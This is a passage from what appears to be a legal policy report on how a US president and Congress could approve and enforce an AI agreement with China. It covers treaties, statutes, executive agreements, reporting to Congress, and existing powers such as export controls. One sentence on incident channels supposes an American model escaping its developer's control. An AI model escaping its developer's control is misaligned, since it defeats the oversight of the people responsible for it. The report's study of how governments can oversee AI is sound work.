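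### Whether a statute can replace a treaty

The Constitution describes only the treaty route, so scholars have argued since the 1940s about whether the president and Congress may use a statute instead. Interchangeability is the view that they may do so on any subject.

NAFTA and the agreement that created the World Trade Organization revived the argument in the 1990s. Laurence Tribe, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, objected to approving such important agreements by statute. Williams sets out the core of Tribe's case in three steps. First, the Treaty Clause implies a distinct power to make treaties. Second, when the Constitution attaches requirements to a power, readers should presume that they bind anyone who uses it, and convenience does not justify avoiding them. Third, ambiguous text does not free any branch of government from the limits it contains. On this view, 61 senators could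 not approve an agreement for which the Constitution requires 66.

Bruce Ackerman of Yale and David Golove defended NAFTA, accepting that practice had departed from the original design but arguing that the country had in effect amended its Constitution in the 1940s without changing the text. In 1945 the House voted for a formal amendment that would have let majorities of both houses approve treaties. The Senate never passed it, but soon accepted major agreements as statutes. In *Laws as treaties?*, Yoo called this theory of unwritten amendments "provocative and idiosyncratic". The theory explains the practice well, but depends on accepting that politicians can amend the Constitution without following its amendment procedure.

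Hathaway makes a more practical case. She argues that the Treaty Clause arose from regional bargains that no longer matter, including some that addressed the concerns of slaveholding states, and that almost no other country makes international law this way. A statute gives the House a vote, prevents a small minority of senators from blocking an agreement, and usually approves and implements the agreement in one step. She argues that a statute can also make the commitment more reliable. Nyarko's finding that treaties last longer is evidence against this claim, at least for the agreements governments have made.

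Hathaway's argument covers only agreements that Congress approves after negotiation. She does not regard advance authority as an adequate substitute for a treaty, because Congress usually plays no further part once it has granted the authority. Congress would also find it difficult to take the authority back, since the president can veto the attempt. If she is right, a statute that let Trump settle the terms of an AI agreement and bring it into force without further approval from Congress would lack the legitimacy that makes this route attractive.

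Yoo rejects Tribe's position because it would cast doubt on more than half a century of practice, including the rules for much of American trade. He also rejects full interchangeability, because a president who lost a treaty vote could resubmit the text as a bill, making the two-thirds requirement pointless. He instead divides agreements by subject. In his view, Congress may approve agreements on matters it can regulate by ordinary legislation, such as trade, while matters outside its powers, or on which its powers overlap with the president's, require treaties.

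This line is hard to draw for an AI agreement, because a cap on companies' computing resembles industry regulation, while a mutual limit between rival powers, enforced by foreign inspectors, resembles arms control. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of foreign relations law who generally accepted interchangeability, warned that using a statute for a major alliance or disarmament agreement might raise doubts. The SALT I precedent and the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, which recognises legislation as an alternative to a treaty, support using a statute, but neither would persuade someone who already accepted Tribe's argument.

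The courts are unlikely to settle whether such an agreement needs the Senate's approval as a treaty. When opponents of NAFTA sued on that ground, a federal appeals court dismissed the case as a political question, meaning one for the elected branches to answer. A company that broke the training cap might raise the same objection in its defense, but the cap would be enforced through an ordinary federal statute, which would be valid if Congress had the power to pass it, whatever the status of the agreement that prompted it.

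The political risk is greater. In 2021 twenty-four senators sponsored a bill to classify any nuclear agreement with Iran as a treaty. Jim Risch, now chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, promoted it. Senators could demand the same for an AI agreement with China, and some who might have supported its terms could vote against it because of the procedure.

### Whether Congress could regulate AI training on its own

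Under Yoo's test, and for any prosecution, the question is whether Congress could pass the cap without an agreement. Article I of the Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce with foreign nations and among the states. The Supreme Court has long allowed Congress to regulate economic activity that, taken as a whole, substantially affects interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court applied this even to people growing marijuana at home for their own medical use.

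Training an advanced model is a much easier case. Developers buy chips from abroad, raise money across the country and sell access to the finished model worldwide. Even a company that trained a model only for its own use would affect the markets for chips, electricity and the products its competitors sell. The Court has set limits on the commerce power. In 1995 it struck down a ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity, and in 2012 it held that the power could not compel people to buy health insurance. A ban on training runs above a certain size would regulate an economic activity and would not force anyone to buy anything.

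Incident reports and inspections raise no greater problem under the commerce power, though constitutional protections for speech and against unreasonable searches would still apply, as they would under the Article II route. The Article II route does have one advantage. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Court held that Congress may pass laws to carry out a treaty even if it could not have passed those laws without the treaty. The example agreement would not need this advantage, since Congress probably already has the power to cap training.

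Government training runs are harder to cover with a congressional-executive agreement, because a military laboratory isn't engaged in commerce. Congress could use its powers over the armed forces and federal spending to restrict such a laboratory, but a president might object that the restriction interfered with command of the military. Yoo would leave this kind of overlap between congressional and presidential powers to treaties. Excluding military runs would make the agreement easier to defend constitutionally, but it would also create a loophole that either side might use.

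### What an AI negotiating statute would contain

An advance statute would have to define what the president may negotiate. For the example agreement, it could list the permitted subjects as incident reporting, inspections and limits on the size of training runs, and state whether the president may offer looser export controls in exchange. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter terms, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would also restrict dangerous AI research. Authority to cap computation would not obviously cover restrictions on research, so Congress would have to mention them in the statute if it wanted to permit them.

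The statute could also require the president to certify, before the agreement took effect, that American agencies could detect a prohibited run in China and that China had put a matching cap into its own law. Trade promotion authority, a model for consultation with Congress, made the quick vote conditional on keeping members informed, which gave presidents a reason to do so. Congress has had less success with direct orders. In 2023 it required daily briefings during future trade negotiations with Taiwan, but President Biden said the executive branch would treat such requirements as non-binding where they infringed on the president's power to negotiate.

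Congress would then have to choose what happens if it does nothing. A rule like section 123 would be fast, but it could bring into force an agreement that most members opposed, and their successors would feel little obligation to keep it. A guaranteed vote by simple majority seems better for the main agreement. It would also help American negotiators, because officials who needed Congress's approval could truthfully tell China that Congress would reject a weaker inspection clause. Hathaway's draft cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed that negotiators with full discretion may find it hard to refuse concessions.

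The section 123 model is better suited to later adjustments. As training methods became more efficient, the parties would need to lower the cap quickly. The statute could let the president agree to reductions within a fixed range, perhaps down to a tenth of the original figure, unless Congress objected within 30 calendar days. Counting calendar days would prevent a recess from lengthening the wait, as it did with the Russian agreement. The range would also help defend the statute in court. The Supreme Court has allowed Congress to delegate more freely in foreign affairs than in domestic ones, but a cap on American companies involves both, and a judge might want clear limits.

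Finally, the statute could set rules for withdrawal and an expiry date for the authority to make new agreements. Existing agreements could continue after that date, but the authority might lapse just as the two countries needed to replace an outdated agreement.

Passing the statute would be the hard part, because opponents could filibuster it even though the later vote on the agreement would need only a simple majority. In June 2015 the Senate voted 60 to 37 to end debate on trade promotion authority, the minimum needed. The advantage is that Congress can do the slow work during negotiations, when members who would hesitate to endorse particular terms may be willing to endorse an attempt. If Trump and Xi signed the example agreement in Miami this month, it would be too late for that, and the president would need 60 senators to pass a single bill approving and implementing it.

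No bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to offer the necessary authority. The closest is the bill Sanders and Casar summarised in September in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and make it American policy to pursue international agreements. Roll Call reported in *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) that the new agency would have to work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. The sponsors' summary includes no procedure for approving those agreements. The Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026 has a title on international cooperation, but it concerns voluntary standards and testing.

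The duty to pursue agreements might also have little effect. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, holds that Congress cannot dictate the timing, scope or aims of negotiations. According to the Congressional Research Service, one federal appeals court took a similar view of a law that ordered the Secretary of State to negotiate a convention on sea turtles. A president who opposed an AI agreement could probably ignore the duty. A law that instead offered the president authority and a quick vote in Congress would avoid this constitutional problem, and might attract more support than the pause. Greg Casar, the bill's House sponsor, said that some people in the technology industry objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. Such a law could meet that objection by delaying the American cap until China's took effect.

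## Agreements the US president makes alone

A president can make an international agreement without a vote in Congress. If the subject falls within the president's own constitutional powers, this can be a sole executive agreement, which binds the United States under international law. Otherwise, the president can make a non-binding commitment. Both can take effect on the day the leaders sign. The American approval time in the formula for entry into force is then zero, and the start date depends on how long China takes to approve the agreement.

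Sole executive agreements, which rest only on the president's own authority, are a small share of executive agreements. A draft restatement of American foreign relations law, excerpted in The ALI Adviser, cites a study of agreements made between 1946 and 1972. About 88 per cent rested at least partly on a statute, and only 5.5 per cent rested solely on the president's authority. Presidents still use sole executive agreements for important matters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has recently cited Article II of the Constitution alone for a security agreement with Ukraine and for the agreement establishing the Board of Peace, an international body that Trump set up. The department often describes the power it relies on as "conduct of foreign relations", a phrase that does not appear in Article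 II.

### What the Supreme Court has allowed

The Court's main decisions concern old debts and seized property. *United States v. Belmont* (1937) was a dispute over money that a Russian metal company had deposited with a New York banker before the Soviet government nationalised the company in 1918. When President Franklin Roosevelt recognised that government in 1933, it transferred its claims to such assets to the United States in an exchange of letters. The United States then sued for the money. The lower courts ruled against it because New York's public policy opposed confiscation, but the Supreme Court reversed their decision. It treated the recognition and the transfer as parts of one bargain, which the president could make without the Senate and which no state could obstruct.

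*United States v. Pink* (1942) involved the same exchange of letters and the New York assets of a Russian insurance company. The Court again held that the agreement overrode state law. It said the president has a "modest implied power" to settle claims that stand in the way of recognising a government.

Neither case tested the president against Congress. *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) came closer. To free the American hostages in Tehran, President Carter had agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company that said Iran owed it more than $3 million, objected. The Court found that emergency legislation allowed the president to cancel court orders that held Iranian assets for creditors. It found no statute that allowed him to suspend the lawsuits, but it upheld the suspension because presidents had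 long settled such claims and Congress had passed laws that took the practice for granted. The Court said it was not recognising an unlimited power to settle claims.

The reasoning followed a scheme from the *Youngstown* steel-seizure case of 1952. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Scope of the President’s Article II Foreign Policy Authorities* (2025) explains that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when Congress has prohibited it. When Congress has been silent, the outcome is uncertain, but the president's position is stronger if Congress has tolerated similar actions in the past. The Court appears to have upheld a president's defiance of a foreign policy statute only once, in a 2015 case about recognising foreign states.

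*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) limited the president's power to enforce international obligations alone. Texas had sentenced José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, to death without telling him, as a treaty required, that he could contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice ruled that he and fifty other Mexicans were entitled to have their cases reviewed, and President George W. Bush directed state courts to comply. The Supreme Court held that the ruling was not enforceable in American courts without legislation, and that the president could not make it so alone. The Court confined the earlier cases to the settlement of claims, where presidents had a long record of acting with Congress's acquiescence. Texas executed Medellín that August, although the United States was still obliged under international law to provide the review.

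If a cap on training runs rested on the president's signature alone, it would resemble the order in *Medellín* much more than the hostage agreement. It would impose a new rule on private companies, and presidents have no history of making such rules by agreement with a foreign government. Unless an existing statute already gave the government power over the run, a company that exceeded the cap would probably win in court, leaving the United States in breach of its promise to China.

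### The rule on armed forces and armaments

Congress has also restricted arms control by executive agreement. Under a provision of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, now 22 U.S.C. 2573(b), the government needs an Article II treaty or further legislation to take any action under that law "or any other Act" that would oblige the United States to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner". This rule was one reason the White House asked both houses to approve the SALT I Interim Agreement in 1972.

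Most of the example agreement would fall outside the rule. Incident reports and inspections give China information that may be valuable to it, but they do not limit American forces. A cap on civilian training runs probably falls outside the rule too, because a company's model is not an armament of the United States. The cap would also limit what the armed forces can get, since the Pentagon buys commercial models, but the statute refers to the armaments themselves, not to every industry that supplies them. If such indirect limits counted, an agreement on aircraft engines or computer chips would also be arms control.

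Military training runs are different. If the cap stopped the Defense Department from training a model to select targets or break into enemy networks, the United States would have accepted a limit on something that looks very like a weapon. The Act does not define "armaments", so government lawyers could disagree. They might also argue that a cap far above anything the Pentagon planned to train was not militarily significant, but that argument would weaken as the Pentagon planned larger training runs.

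A president determined to act alone could argue that the rule restricts only action under an "Act", while a sole executive agreement rests on the Constitution. Senators would not accept this reading. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it declared that further agreements limiting American arms in a militarily significant way could be made only as treaties, which would rule out even agreements approved by statute. Courts might never resolve this question or the dispute over whether statutes can replace treaties. China would still have to consider whether a cap with such doubtful legal authority would survive serious opposition in Washington.

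The rule also applies only to obligations. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later. Neither promise was binding, and Congress did not vote on them. A president could similarly order the Pentagon to stay below a training cap as long as China's military did the same.

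### How Obama joined the Paris Agreement

Acting with Congress and acting alone are often less distinct than the three American categories imply. President Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change without a new vote in Congress, although the agreement is binding under international law. The United States signed it in April 2016 and formally accepted it on 3 September, at a joint ceremony with China. The agreement entered into force on 4 November, 196 days after the American signature.

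Obama's lawyers could draw on several sources of authority. The Senate had consented in 1992 to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which committed the United States to report on its emissions and its policies for reducing them. The Clean Air Act gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power to regulate greenhouse gases. The president's own power over diplomacy covered much of the rest.

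American negotiators had to keep the Paris Agreement within what the president could approve alone. In 1992 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had said that any later agreement setting emissions targets would have to come back to the Senate. The Paris Agreement therefore requires each country to submit a target and report on its progress, but not to meet the target. On the last day of the talks, the Americans found that one sentence about rich countries' targets used "shall" where they had expected "should", and they would not accept the text until the organisers changed the word.

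Avoiding a vote thus made the agreement weaker and left the United States dependent on powers that agencies already had. Those powers were not secure, as the Supreme Court had suspended the EPA's main rule on power plants in February 2016, two months before the signature. Trump later withdrew the United States from the agreement twice.

An AI agreement could copy this structure. Each country would be legally bound to announce a cap on its own training runs and to report how it was applying the cap, but it could choose the level and would not be legally bound to stay within it. The president would have much less existing law to build on, because the Senate has approved no general treaty on AI and Congress has passed no equivalent of the Clean Air Act for training runs. The structure also suits AI less well than climate change, because a country that exceeds its training cap may gain a decisive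 lead over the other, whereas one that misses its emissions target makes a shared problem slightly worse. China would have little reason to accept real restraint in return for a US cap that Washington could change at any time.

### The two Iran deals

Non-binding commitments avoid most of these legal difficulties. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor and former Justice Department official, wrote in Executive Functions' *The Iran Deal* that they face no real constitutional constraints and only a few statutory ones that are easy to meet. The president still needs legal authority to carry them out.

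The best-known example is the 2015 deal that exchanged limits on Iran's nuclear programme for relief from sanctions. The State Department told a member of Congress that November that the deal was an unsigned set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement. Goldsmith notes that the deal took twenty months of intensive negotiation and lasted about two and a half years, until Trump abandoned it in May 2018. Making the deal non-binding spared Obama the wait for approval but did not shorten the talks.

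The legal form of the second deal is less obvious. On 17 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum of understanding in Versailles, and President Masoud Pezeshkian of Iran signed it in Tehran. The memorandum declared an end to the war that had begun in February and gave the two countries 60 days to negotiate a final settlement. Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) gives the full text, in which the parties "undertake" and "agree" to do things, which is the language of a binding agreement. But the text has no clauses on entry into force, amendment, disputes or termination. Its last paragraph promises that a "binding" UN Security Council resolution will endorse the final deal, which suggests that the drafters were leaving legal force for later.

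In the International Law and Security Forum's *Five Key Legal Questions About the June 2026 U.S.-Iran Memorandum of Understanding*, Orde Kittrie, who negotiated nuclear agreements with Russia as a State Department lawyer, found the memorandum's text ambiguous. He quoted Duncan Hollis, another former department lawyer, who called the memorandum's status "decidedly murky". Kittrie also argued that the Iran review act applied whether or not the memorandum was binding, and that the Treasury broke the act by easing oil sanctions four days after Congress received the text. The administration evidently disagreed, but had not published its reasons.

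The United States considers the memorandum with Iran non-binding. The Congressional Research Service lists it among the non-binding instruments that the State Department reported to Congress. Iran's lawyers could still argue from the word "undertake" that the text is binding, like the minutes that Bahrain and Qatar signed. Negotiators who want an AI commitment to be non-binding should say so in the text.

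The Iran memorandum broke down before its status could matter much. Within about a week, Iran was firing on ships that used a route under American protection, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *US-Iran peace deal misses 60-day deadline* (2026). American strikes resumed on 7 July, twenty days after the signing. Trump told Congress that military operations had restarted, and he brought back the blockade. But in mid-July neither side had formally declared the memorandum void, according to Xinhua's *Is the U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding still alive?* (2026). The 60-day deadline passed in August without a settlement, and Nakhoul and Irish's *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) described a stalemate in mid-November.

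Two countries that had been at war for months might have broken a treaty just as quickly, so it would be unfair to blame the memorandum's failure on its non-binding form. The memorandum was also vague about who would control shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the issue over which the fighting resumed. The 2015 deal was also non-binding, but it ran to more than a hundred pages with its annexes and included detailed inspection rules. Those details helped it function while both governments wanted it to, but they could not stop a new president from leaving.

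### What Congress learns, and when

Congress has mostly responded to these practices by demanding information. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress every binding agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its entry into force. Amendments passed in 2022 and effective from September 2023 extended the duty to non-binding instruments likely to have a significant impact on American foreign policy. They also cover any others that the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks about in writing.

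Every month the State Department must now send congressional leaders and the two committees the texts that American officials concluded in the previous month, along with the legal authority for each. The department must report each text again when it takes effect, and publish most of them within 120 days after that. Before signing a binding agreement, an agency must also consult the department, whose lawyers check the agreement's legal basis. Non-binding instruments need no such clearance, which is another reason they are faster.

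The department often misses the deadlines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined 311 agreements and instruments reported between October 2023 and March 2025. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) found that 90 of them (29%) were late, by an average of 2.3 monthly reports. Congress learned of one agreement about five months after officials concluded it. Non-binding instruments were late slightly less often (22 of 88) than binding agreements (68 of 223).

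Suppose Trump and Xi signed a non-binding AI commitment in Miami in mid-December. The State Department would have to send Congress the text by the end of January. If it were late by the average amount, it would arrive in April. The White House can move much faster if it chooses, and Congress had the Iran memorandum within a day. Under the ordinary timetable, the memorandum would not have been due until the end of July, more than three weeks after the strikes resumed.

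The Act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so some AI commitments could escape it altogether. Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can’t Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn’t Know About*, reports that the Defense Department identified more than 6,000 non-binding agreements in response to a lawsuit by three law professors. If the American and Chinese militaries make their promised memorandum on crisis communication non-binding, it could easily fall under this exemption. The Act also requires officials to write down the substance of binding oral agreements, but it has no clear equivalent for non-binding ones. Congress would want a written text of a promise like the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, which Bessent has described in two different ways.

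Enforcement of the reporting requirement is weak but may be improving. Congress has twice cut off funds for unreported agreements, though each time the money became available again once the State Department sent the text. Nixon proposes making the cut-off automatic for any late report, so that Congress would have to vote to release the money. The publisher of Lawfare, a legal affairs website, has sued the department for failing to publish texts on time, and on 31 August 2026 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. Even if the department reported every agreement fully and on time, Congress would still have to pass a law, probably over a veto, to stop one from taking effect.

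### Which AI promises a president can make alone

The strongest precedents for a president acting alone are agreements on communication channels. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and in 1988 to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. All three agreements took effect on signature, and none went to the Senate as a treaty. They didn't limit either country's weapons or impose duties on private companies.

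The AI incident channel announced in September could become a binding agreement in the same way. For example, the president could promise that the government would tell China within a day of learning that an American model had escaped its developer's control. This would cover only incidents the government knew about, and the president could not require companies to report incidents to the government just by signing an agreement with Xi.

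The president could also agree to have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation exchange test methods or results with a Chinese counterpart. The center published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. But Congress controls the budget and could bar the center from spending money on such exchanges. It has imposed a similar ban on NASA and the White House science office since 2011, which stops them from spending money on bilateral work with China without specific permission. The Justice Department objected that such a ban could not restrict the president's diplomacy, but an agency that wants its funding renewed has good reason to comply.

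| Term | Could the president alone make it binding? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline or incident channel | Yes | Similar agreements date back to 1963 |
| Notice of incidents known to the government | Yes | The executive branch already has the information |
| Tests by government agencies | Yes, within their budgets and existing law | The president directs the agencies |
| Incident reports from companies | No | The duty falls on private firms |
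| Inspections of private data centres | Only where the owners consent | The president cannot sign away their right to refuse |
| Cap on private training runs | No | *Medellín* prevents the president from making the domestic rule alone |
| Cap on military training runs | Probably not | The Arms Control and Disarmament Act requires a treaty or statute for significant limits |

"No" here means that the president could not lawfully make and keep a promise without further authority. China might still hold the United States to the signature under the rule on manifest violations. The State Department's internal procedure is meant to prevent this mismatch between the president's authority and the country's obligations. Before approving a binding agreement, the department's lawyers consider whether the United States can carry it out without new legislation, how similar agreements were made in the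 past, and what Congress would prefer. All three considerations would count against a sole executive agreement containing the full cap.

The president could make a non-binding commitment to any of the terms in the table. For a cap on private runs, that would mean promising to seek legislation and asking companies to comply in the meantime. The few American companies able to train the largest models might agree, especially if they believed their Chinese competitors were under the same limit. But each would also have to trust its American rivals, and if one company refused, the others could come under pressure to refuse too.

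## Making an agreement binding on US AI companies

A law would solve that problem by holding every American developer to the same cap. Approving an agreement does not create such a law, even if the Senate vote is unanimous. For example, the United States became bound in April 1997 by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opens private chemical plants to international inspectors. Inspections of American plants did not begin until May 2000, because Congress and the Commerce Department still had to write the domestic rules.

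### Which promises need a statute

The Constitution makes treaties part of "the supreme Law of the Land", along with federal statutes, but American courts apply only some treaty provisions directly. Self-executing provisions become federal law that judges can apply as soon as the treaty takes effect, while non-self-executing provisions first need implementing legislation from Congress. Lower courts have assumed that the same distinction applies to executive agreements, according to Mulligan, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on the point.

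Courts decide whether a treaty provision is self-executing mainly by its wording. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that a clause under which national courts "shall" enforce arbitration agreements was self-executing, unlike the promise in *Medellín* to "undertake to comply". The Senate can also settle the question by declaring, when it consents to a treaty, that a provision is not self-executing.

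Negotiators could write into the example agreement that no company shall train a model above the cap. A court might then treat the cap as federal law, but it would have no criminal penalties or budget. Lower courts have stated or suggested that a treaty cannot by itself create crimes, spend money or raise taxes, because the Constitution leaves those powers to Congress. In 1978, for example, a federal appeals court let President Carter hand over the Panama Canal Zone by treaty, but said that spending federal money would require an act of Congress. Congress would therefore have to pass a statute to punish training runs above the cap and to pay the officials who look for them.

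Inspections of private data centres are subject to the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. The Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant if a business owner refused to let them in, and no treaty can override the Constitution. Without a statute providing for such warrants, the owner of a data centre could turn inspectors away. The statute can set the conditions for issuing warrants, allow foreign inspectors to accompany American officials, and protect the trade secrets they see.

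People have long disagreed about whether Congress has a duty to pass such laws. When the House debated paying for a treaty with Britain in 1796, Alexander Hamilton argued that the House had to provide the money, while James Madison, then a member, argued that it could use its own judgement. No court has settled the question. In practice, members who dislike an agreement can vote against carrying it out.

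### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons. Because many of their ingredients also have civilian uses, it requires chemical companies to declare certain products and accept inspections. The United States signed it on 13 January 1993. The Senate consented by 74 to 26 on 24 April 1997. President Clinton ratified it the next day because he wanted the United States to be a founding member of the new inspection body when the Convention entered into force on 29 April.

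Congress had not yet passed the implementing law. The Senate approved a bill in May 1997, but the House combined it with sanctions on foreign companies that helped Iran build missiles, and Clinton vetoed the combined bill in June 1998. Congress passed the law as part of a large spending bill, which Clinton signed on 21 October 1998, 540 days after the Convention took effect. The Commerce Department took another fourteen months to publish its regulations.

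During the gap, the government could open its own sites to inspectors, who began visiting the Army's chemical weapons facilities in 1997. But the government could not compel private companies to admit inspectors or to file their declarations, which were due thirty days after the Convention entered into force. Prosecutors also could not charge anyone with the new crimes that the Convention required each party to create. Other governments complained that their chemical plants were being inspected while American plants were not.

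The implementing law also weakened the bargain by allowing the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security and by forbidding inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. Chinese negotiators would benefit from reading the American implementing bill for an AI agreement before exchanging instruments of ratification. If the example agreement followed the Convention's course, China would be admitting American inspectors for three years while American companies could turn Chinese inspectors away. China would almost certainly suspend its side long before the three years were up.

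Congress would also need to write the law clearly. Federal prosecutors used the 1998 act against a woman who had spread toxic chemicals on the mailbox of her husband's lover, causing a minor burn. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the act did not cover her crime, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to reach local crimes that states normally handle. Training a frontier model is hardly a local matter, but a vague cap would still encourage lawsuits.

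### Powers the president already has

A president might try to avoid the gap by using existing statutes. The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to covering incident reports. Section 705 lets the president demand information from companies and inspect their premises where this helps administer the Act. President Biden used the Act in October 2023 to order companies to report plans to train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of safety tests. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

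A future president could revive that requirement and extend it to cover incidents. But the Act's purpose is to keep American industry ready for national defence, and a company could argue that keeping China informed is unrelated to that purpose. The Act also makes the information confidential unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence. The maximum penalty for refusing to comply is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

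The Act's best-known power lets the president put defence orders ahead of private ones and allocate scarce materials and facilities. Government lawyers could try to impose a training cap by allocating computing power to other uses. But presidents have mostly used this power to obtain things the country needed, which is very different from forbidding a company to use its own computers.

Export controls can take effect on AI companies within hours. On the evening of 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a letter ordering it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, including its own employees (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). By midnight Anthropic had disabled both models for all users worldwide, according to the R Street Institute. Two weeks later, Commerce sent another letter allowing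 selected partners to use Mythos again (quoted in Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

Just Security notes that Commerce has regularly sent chip exporters letters of this kind, which privately tell a company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called their extension to AI models unprecedented. Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible, but a Harvard Law Review essay identified weaknesses. One rule that Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a set list of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

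Even if the letter was lawful, it restricted only who could use finished models. A company could obey it and still train a model ten times larger, provided it kept foreign nationals away from the work. Commerce might use licences as leverage, for instance by approving foreign sales only for developers that stayed below the cap and reported incidents. The pressure would be strong because developers sell worldwide, but a judge could well question whether a limit on training in the United States had enough to do with exports.

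Export policy is also easy to reverse. The Trump administration banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in December permitted sales of the far more powerful H200 (Khawam 2026, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*). Congress delegated these powers and could narrow them. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed 42 to 2 in January 2026, would forbid sales of the most advanced chips to China and give Congress 30 days to review others. If it became law, a president could offer China much less in return for a training cap.

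The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is an even weaker basis. A president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can use it to block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. That could cover a Chinese company renting American computing power, but it would be hard to apply to an American company training models on its own chips.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court made it harder to stretch the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in this way. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* it held, by 6 to 3, that the Act's power to "regulate" imports did not include the power to impose tariffs. The same judges would be unlikely to read the Act as authorising a cap on domestic computing, which, unlike a tariff, does not concern imports. Three of the six also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a president who claims a power of great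 economic importance must show clear authorisation from Congress. That reasoning could threaten a cap under the Defense Production Act too. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that the doctrine has no place in foreign affairs, and government lawyers would surely repeat his argument to defend an agreement with China.

### The 2026 review arrangements

The administration's system for reviewing advanced models is mostly voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed agencies to design a framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Under the order's text, this section cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Leading companies accepted the framework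 at a White House meeting in August, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Adam Conner argued in August that the system was voluntary in name only, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration. He described how, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI restricted the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said publicly that the government had requested this. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. Companies evidently comply with informal requests when they believe a harsher order may follow. A president who wanted a training cap could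 use that fear, though a company that sued would expose how little legal basis the requests had.

Trump added a separate accord with six companies on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to review the results. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text raises the possibility of turning the promised steps into law later. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline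 to finish their work. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop advanced models, are not among the six.

An external auditor could check whether a company was keeping to a voluntary cap. The review framework would be less useful for this, because the government gets access shortly before release, when the large training run is usually over.

| Power | Incident reports | Inspections | Cap on private training runs | How a successor could drop it |
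|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Probably, to the US government | Possibly by American officials; doubtful for foreign ones | Very doubtful | Revoke the order |
| Export controls | Perhaps as a licence condition | Perhaps as a licence condition | Only through indirect pressure | Send a new letter or change the rule |
| Emergency economic powers | Only where foreigners have an interest | Doubtful | Only for foreign customers | End the emergency, or let it lapse after a year |
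| 2026 review framework and accord | If companies agree | If companies agree | If companies agree | Stop asking |

### What the pending bills would add

On 4 December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three bills that would give the government firmer powers. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, while Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Neither bill would cap training. A developer that cannot release a model has less reason to train it, but may still want the model for its own research.

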